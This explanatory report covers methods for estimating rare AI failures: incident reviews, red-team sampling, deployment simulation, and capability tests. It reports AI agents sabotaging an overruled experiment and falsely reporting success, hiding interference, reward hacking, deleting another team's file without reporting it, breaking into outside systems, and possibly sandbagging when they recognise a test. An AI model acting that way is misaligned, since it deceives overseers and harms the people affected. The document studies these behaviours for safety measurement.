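The entries can't be used to calculate a rate, either. METR found more than 100 instances of cheating in its tests and included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the 82% result for Mythos 5 would not qualify.

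In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an agent that had erased its logs would be much less likely to appear on the list, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

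### METR's independent investigation

METR also searched its own tests after the summer's incidents and reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders (METR, 2026).

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement allowed METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. This access could partly check the company's searches, especially if METR chooses its own transcripts and doesn't rely only on Claude to read them. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees.

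METR has since published two other pieces of work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. Under similar terms, readers of the incident investigation would at least know if important evidence was missing.

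If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR did not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December.

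## Red-team sampling: estimating how often a model will do something rare

Anthropic's search could find only what its models had done in existing runs. In red-team sampling, a developer runs a model on many new inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour and records how often it occurs. This can reveal a failure before it harms anyone, but the tests involve far fewer queries than real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day.

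### The gap between testing and use

If every query has the same small probability p of producing a behaviour, independently of the others, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in N queries is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

Suppose that a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10 million queries.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
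| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost certain |

If a model fails once in 10 million queries, a developer who runs 10,000 tests will almost certainly see no failures, but the first billion user queries will produce about 100. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures per billion queries.

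The expected number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates from tests by the expected number of queries, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts any failure to refuse and gibberish. The gaps between models changed with the definition.

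Running more tests soon becomes impractical, since it takes about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, named the general problem "low probability estimation". They point out that plain sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in 10 billion from one that is 10 billion times smaller, because in both cases the output almost always never appears in the sample. They worked on a simple version, estimating how likely it is that a particular word (or piece of a word) will be the model's top prediction for what comes next.

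### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests that produce no failures. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a refusal on the first try may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Each query therefore has an "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Even when no query in a test set produces a failure, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others.

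The method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or, for a fixed piece of text, by reading the probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to S, the share of queries that score higher: ln S = aψ + b.
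5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back to a probability.

Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives:

**Q(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a**

The corresponding elicitation probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the points at the top of the range lie close to a line.

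In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. Extending it gives the last three rows of the table.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in this number exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
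| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Trying each of 1,000 test queries once would probably produce no failure. Among a million queries, the worst would cause a failure about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one bad answer if each query gets one answer. That chance can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a bad answer, because many small probabilities add up.

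The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and looked for any that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions. The actions involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or moving its own weights or other important information elsewhere.

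The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or for up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one bad answer. The table converts the forecasts' average errors into multiples. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Average error | Average error of the simpler method |
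|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 320-fold |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

A few very bad forecasts account for much of the 50-fold average error. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low give a developer false confidence, and this method's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

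Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues expect that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation than their experiments did, but on the logarithmic scale they use, it would be about twice as much. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, while their experiments covered roughly a thousandfold. There is no data on whether the line stays straight over the longer distance.

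### Faster ways to measure small probabilities

Other researchers try to measure a small probability without extrapolating. In importance sampling, testers use inputs that are likely to cause failures more often than they occur in real use, then correct for the difference. Suppose that one real query in 100,000 is a certain kind of attack, and that 1,000 test attacks produce 20 harmful answers, a rate of 2%. These attacks would then cause a harmful answer in one real query in 5 million. The testers needed only 1,000 runs, but they also had to know how common the attack is among real queries.

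According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), earlier work of this kind needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than usual to measure the probability of harmful outputs that occur about one time in 10,000. But some versions need examples of the failure to start from, and finding those can be as hard as the original problem.

Another approach, called splitting, breaks a rare event into several steps that are each common enough to measure. If one input in ten passes a first threshold on the way to failure, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on through six thresholds, the failure has a probability of one in a million. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, though only for single-word outputs of models with one to four layers,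 far smaller than commercial ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea while the model is still writing an answer, shifting effort to the partial answers that look most informative.

The best method can depend on which errors matter more. When Parulekar and Liu penalised estimates equally for being too high or too low, splitting often did best. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate the risk. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates.

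*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) compares estimating how often a model will do something rare with estimating how common a rare disease is, and describes the work on language models as still at an early stage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) warns that deliberately producing many severe failures may be unsafe even in a test. That is one reason to extrapolate from near-failures instead.

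### Random samples and targeted searches

OpenAI has tried to forecast how often its models will misbehave in conversations with users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a newer model write the next reply, then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. Because the sample was drawn at random from real conversations, the rate among the new replies is a forecast of the rate after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

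The company also tests models on "challenging prompts", which are real queries that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two approaches on misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

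The random sample did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change was about as accurate overall, because many rates barely changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the test software and the real product.

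Outsiders can use the same approach with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data.

A targeted search starts from an imagined failure and looks for conditions that produce it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, presents case studies found this way. The researchers thought of situations in which an AI agent might do harm, then simulated and kept adjusting them. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at a fictional AI project and objected to an experiment on another model. After the project's leader overruled it, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded.

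Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs of this scenario and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 combined runs.

The 11 runs are good evidence that Gemini can behave this way, but 55% is not its rate of sabotage in real use. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. Lynch and colleagues advise caution about all their frequency estimates for this reason, and consider 20 runs too few to rank the models. A model may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would have provoked it to sabotage. And nobody knows how often a real agent has its objections overruled while it still has access to the files.

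Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss important ones by looking in the wrong place. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a way to search for failures and estimate their rate together. The method got 12 models to consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and estimated how likely this was among a reference set of prompts. The estimate's relevance to real use depends on how closely those prompts resemble the ones people actually send.

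Epidemiologists face a similar problem with sentinel sites, which are selected clinics or laboratories that report on a disease in detail. The volunteer laboratories in the Belgian study of legionnaires' disease were sentinel sites. A site with many patients can show what a disease looks like and whether it is becoming more common there. To calculate a national rate, researchers also need to know how many people the site serves and how they differ from the rest of the population. The sabotage scenario is like a clinic chosen because it already had many patients, so its rate of sabotage can't be used alone to estimate the rate elsewhere.

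### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that this test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

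Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Gray Swan tested 20 models, including these seven. The scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
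| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested the models on the same scenarios and keeps the details private so that developers can't train on them. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is therefore probably real, though small differences may not be.

As with the rare triggers in Anthropic's hacking tests, how often agents cheat in ordinary use depends on how often a task gives them the chance. If one task in 1,000 does, and agents respond as they did in the test, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on eight tasks in a million and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. If one task in ten does, both rates would be 100 times as high.

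An average can also hide where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as a model that cheated in 0.8% of the runs of every scenario. A company whose work always resembled that one scenario would see the first model cheat on one task in five and the second on fewer than one in 100.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that these rates also matter for more serious settings. There is some evidence for this. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI),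 describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. But a link between minor and serious misconduct isn't enough to calculate the rate of one from the rate of the other. A model that cheats in 4% of Gray Swan's runs may break into outside systems far less often, or never.

### When test queries differ from real ones

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues require the test set to include the kinds of queries that will cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with real user prompts from WildChat labeled "toxic". They measured how likely each prompt was to make a model begin its reply with an offensive word, then used the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest in a larger set. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

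They also built a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains no attacks, the line through the ordinary prompts carries no information about the prompts most likely to succeed.

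The same thing could happen in the invented example above, where the forecast for 100,000 queries was one in 60. Suppose one query in 50,000 used a trick that works half the time. The true figure would be one in two, about 30 times the forecast, but 1,000 test queries would have a 98% chance of not including the trick.

Even without a special kind of query, the top scores may not follow a straight line. The forecast will be too low if they rise faster than the line and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password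 later in its reply, but they found no such leaks when they checked.

### When one failure leads to another

The formula for at least one failure assumes that queries fail independently, which can be untrue when AI agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of them did so when the cheat was labelled as accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

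A rate measured on agents working alone would therefore be far too low for a team. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are dependent. If failures were independent and occurred once per 10 million queries on average, a billion queries would produce about 100 failures, and the chance of seeing none would be negligible. If the same failures came in bursts of 100, a billion queries would produce one burst on average, with a 37% chance of none. The average number of failures is the same, but with bursts the developer is much more likely to see a clean record first and then 100 failures at once.

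Ordinary chatbots can have bursts too, without any contact between conversations. If someone publishes a new way to get past a model's safeguards, thousands of users can try it on the same day.

### Models that recognise a test

A sample is also misleading if the model behaves differently during tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

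GPT-5.2 also sometimes wrote in its reasoning, unprompted, that someone might be testing its alignment. It did this in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, which is a strong reason to build tests from real conversations.

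If a model suspects a test, the estimated risk could be too low because the model behaves better than usual, or too high because it decides that nobody can be hurt and behaves worse. Mythos 5 may have done the latter when it treated real systems as a simulation. In 12 of 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The rates are too similar, and the runs too few, to show whether its suspicion affected its behavior.

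Agents are harder to test realistically because they act on files and networks, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 records of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past responses, a checking model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

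### Catastrophes that need a new situation

Some failures require conditions that no past user has created, such as a new tool, a new kind of access or a large group of agents with a shared goal. For these, the assumption that test queries resemble future ones fails completely, and so does the assumption about the shape of the tail, because the line describes only the old kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed.

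Failures may not be independent, since a new tool can reach millions of users in the same week. Nobody knows whether the model would behave differently under test until somebody builds a test of the new situation.

More data helps only with situations that already occur. For failures too rare to appear in a random sample, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be enough if a model's new abilities or tools created a danger that old conversations don't bring out.

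Their method can find problems like calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Ordinary questions were enough to trigger it, so an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. The same audit could not have produced the break-in at Hugging Face, because no ordinary ChatGPT conversation contained a group of agents with a shared message board, a hacking test they couldn't solve and a way onto the internet. To reproduce the break-in, someone would have had to think of that combination and build it.

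## Capability tests: finding a danger before it has caused an incident

A capability test checks whether a model can do something dangerous, even if it never has. The tester needs an idea of what to look for, but doesn't need a victim or an earlier case. In late 2026, governments learned from such tests about a danger that had not yet led to any known attack.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet

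On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

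Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies had already announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of this from the US through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre told journalists the discovery was new and valid.

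The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their switch several years from now but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

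The NSA urged operators of the government's classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Its guidance tells them to list the public-key algorithms they use and decide what to do about equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, so some of the hurry predates the disclosure.

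No incident record could have supplied this warning, because there was no known attack. Even the first attacks might have gone unrecorded, since people usually don't notice when an attacker has read their encrypted messages. The weaknesses had always existed, but the chance that somebody would find them had changed.

Withholding the models from release would not remove the danger, because another developer's model could find the same weaknesses. The warning is therefore most useful to the people who run the affected systems.

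A milder result had appeared on 28 July in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The simplified version has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected systems in use. Cryptographers routinely attack simplified ciphers to see how much safety margin the full version has, and such partial successes can give warning, as near misses do.

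### How testers design a capability test

Testers begin with a threat model, a specific account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and which steps currently stop them. The claim that a beginner could use a chatbot to learn laboratory skills that normally require a teacher is specific enough to test, whereas "AI could help terrorists" is too vague.

Testers then choose tasks to stand in for the hard steps of an attack. Testing the whole attack would often be illegal or dangerous, so biologists substitute a harmless virus for a dangerous one, and security researchers build a fictional company for the model to hack. The substitute has to be hard for the same reasons as the real step. For example, a written exam is the wrong test if the real obstacle is having steady hands and a feel for healthy cells.

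The result also has to be compared with what people could already do without the model. Suppose beginners with a model complete 30% of the tasks. If beginners with a search engine complete 28%, the model has added almost nothing, but if they complete 3%, the model has made beginners ten times as successful. The increase due to the model is called uplift.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold that triggers a safeguard, preferably before seeing the results. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned to release the model widely but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

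### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Most tests of biological risk use written questions or computer tasks. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put beginners in a real laboratory. Their threat model was a person with little training who tries to make a virus from its published genetic sequence without expert help.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters to block dangerous questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals but no instructions,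 and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Success rate that experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
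| Success at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The experts had expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse. The comparison is weak, though, because so few people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. The main result is therefore good evidence against the enormous effect some people feared, but poor evidence that AI made no difference.

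Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered measure.

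The participants' records suggest why AI helped so little. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

Computer-based tests have shown larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. A developer who relied on such results alone would have expected much more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found. But the laboratory trial may understate the danger from a team that includes a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better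 question.

The trial also simplified the problem, since participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. They worked on separate tasks without joining them into one project. The biggest limitation now is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. An eight-week trial takes months to organise and analyse, so careful human studies will usually cover models that developers have already replaced.

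### Scoring flu viruses before they cause a pandemic

Public health agencies face the same problem with flu viruses that circulate in animals. Any of them might cause a pandemic, and counting human cases reveals little about a virus that doesn't yet spread between people. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* scores such viruses in advance.

Experts answer two separate questions. The first, emergence, is how great the risk is that the virus will acquire the ability to spread easily among people. The second, impact, is how much harm it would do if it did. They score the virus from 1 to 10 on the same ten elements for both questions but give the elements different weights. In CDC's example of a ranking, 1 is the most important:

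| Element | Rank for emergence | Rank for impact |
|---|---|---|
| Human infections so far | 1 | 3 |
| Spread between laboratory animals | 2 | 8 |
| How well the virus attaches to human cells | 3 | 6 |
| Existing immunity among people | 4 | 2 |
| Which animals it infects, and their contact with people | 5 | 10 |
| Genetic signs of danger to humans | 6 | 7 |
| Similarity to existing vaccines | 7 | 5 |
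| How widespread it is in animals | 8 | 9 |
| Severity of the disease | 9 | 1 |
| Whether antiviral drugs work | 10 | 4 |

For each question, the agency multiplies every element's score by its weight and adds up the results:

**total score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀**

A total below 4 means low risk, 4 to 7.9 moderate and 8 or more high.

A hypothetical example shows why two totals are better than one. Virus A spreads well among laboratory animals but causes mild disease, while virus B spreads poorly but causes severe disease.

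| | Score for A | Score for B | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread between animals | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Lack of human immunity | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Severity | 2 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Virus A scores 6.5 for emergence and 3.5 for impact, while virus B scores 3.6 and 7.1. An agency might therefore watch A closely for signs of human spread and stockpile a vaccine against B. Averaging each virus's two scores would obscure this difference, giving 5.0 for A and about 5.4 for B.

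The tool combines surveillance data, such as case reports of human infections, with laboratory tests, such as whether the virus spreads between animals. The animal test is close to a capability test because it measures what the virus can do under controlled conditions. An AI developer could likewise combine records of incidents and near misses with test results, and assess the likelihood of a disaster separately from its size.

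CDC (2024) used the tool on an H5N1 bird flu virus from a person infected in Texas and rated it a moderate pandemic risk. CDC gave two more recent H5N1 viruses the same rating in May 2025, according to *us cdc results of influenza risk* (2025), a copy of a CDC notice. CDC's *Risk to People in the United States from Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* rates the current risk to the general public as low. This is compatible with the moderate ratings, which concern what the viruses might become.

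A presentation hosted by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, lists four types of flu virus for which these scores informed government decisions about developing and buying vaccines.

CDC emphasises that the tool can't predict the next pandemic. The scores depend on expert judgement and often on scarce data, so each expert gives a range of scores that they would accept from a colleague. The scores are not probabilities, so a virus with an emergence score of 8 is not twice as likely to cause a pandemic as one with a score of 4. There is also no formula for converting the two totals into an expected number of deaths.

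### From ability to expected harm

A capability test has a similar gap, because a model's ability to help with an attack doesn't determine how many attacks will happen. For a biological attack, the expected number is:

**expected successful attacks = attempts × chance of success without AI × uplift**

A controlled trial estimates only the last factor. The table uses an invented number of attempts, an invented chance of success, and Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for completing all three central tasks. That estimate was 1.3, and the top of its interval was 2.4.

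| | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Uplift | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.0013 |
| Top of the interval | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.0024 |
| More people try | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 | 0.013 |

With these figures, a tenfold rise in attempts matters more than the difference between the central estimate and the top of the interval. A laboratory trial can't measure how many people would try, and AI could raise that number by making the project look easier. The trial's participants also used models without safety filters, whereas an attacker using a public product would first have to get past its filters.

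This seriously limits the use of test results to forecast deaths, but it matters less for choosing safeguards. If a model can't do any of the hard steps, a developer can postpone expensive precautions. If it can do most of them, the argument that the harm has never happened is much weaker, because the conditions for the harm have changed.

### Abilities that a test fails to find

A success in a fair test proves that a model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or given up too soon. If a model completes a dangerous step in 5% of attempts, a test with one attempt has a 95% chance of missing the capability, and a test with 20 attempts still has a 36% chance. An attacker who can recognise success may keep trying until an attempt works.

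Weak prompting may have affected the biology trial. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for analysis, although a photograph of their cells might have gotten them better advice. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result. Hong and colleagues think more skilled users might get more out of the same models, and they advise against treating their estimate as a worst case.

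Testers can reduce the problem by training the participants better, giving the model useful tools and allowing many attempts. Developers also switch off safeguards for these tests, as Anthropic did in the hacking exercises that went wrong.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a model recognises a test and its answers could lead to restrictions, a poor score may hide a real ability. GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly all traditional tests, so recent models may well have the opportunity to sandbag, though that isn't evidence that they do. Testers can look for scores that are strangely low compared with a model's results on similar tasks. They can also train the model on the dangerous tasks, which would reward it for showing what it can do. Neither check is certain to work on a model that hides its ability consistently.

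Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model that cheats, as some did in the AI Security Institute's evaluations, will look more capable than it is. Testers therefore need to read how a model solved a task before they count the solution. The cryptographic weaknesses are unusual because other experts can check the mathematics without trusting the model or the test.

Even perfect testing covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. Testers get many of their ideas from threat lists compiled from expert analysis, and others from incidents. Anthropic, for example, built its exercise with an impossible hacking task only after its models had broken into real companies. Tests of broad abilities, such as advanced mathematics or hacking, can reveal a danger even if nobody has imagined the particular attack, as long as someone considers what else the ability could be used for.

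### The cost of an alarm

A test that rarely misses a dangerous model will also flag some harmless ones. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average it will flag 1.8 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms will be false. A slower and more accurate second test, such as a laboratory trial, could identify the false alarms. While that test was running, the developers of the harmless models would lose sales, and their customers would go without a useful product.

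The cryptography warning was real, but it was so vague that it had some of the effects of a false alarm. On 30 November, two days before the government's announcement, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Otto's article on the NSA's warning linked it to this research, although the companies later explained that the two were unrelated. The mistake could have led readers to believe that the new standards were the vulnerable ones and to delay the switch that the NSA was recommending.

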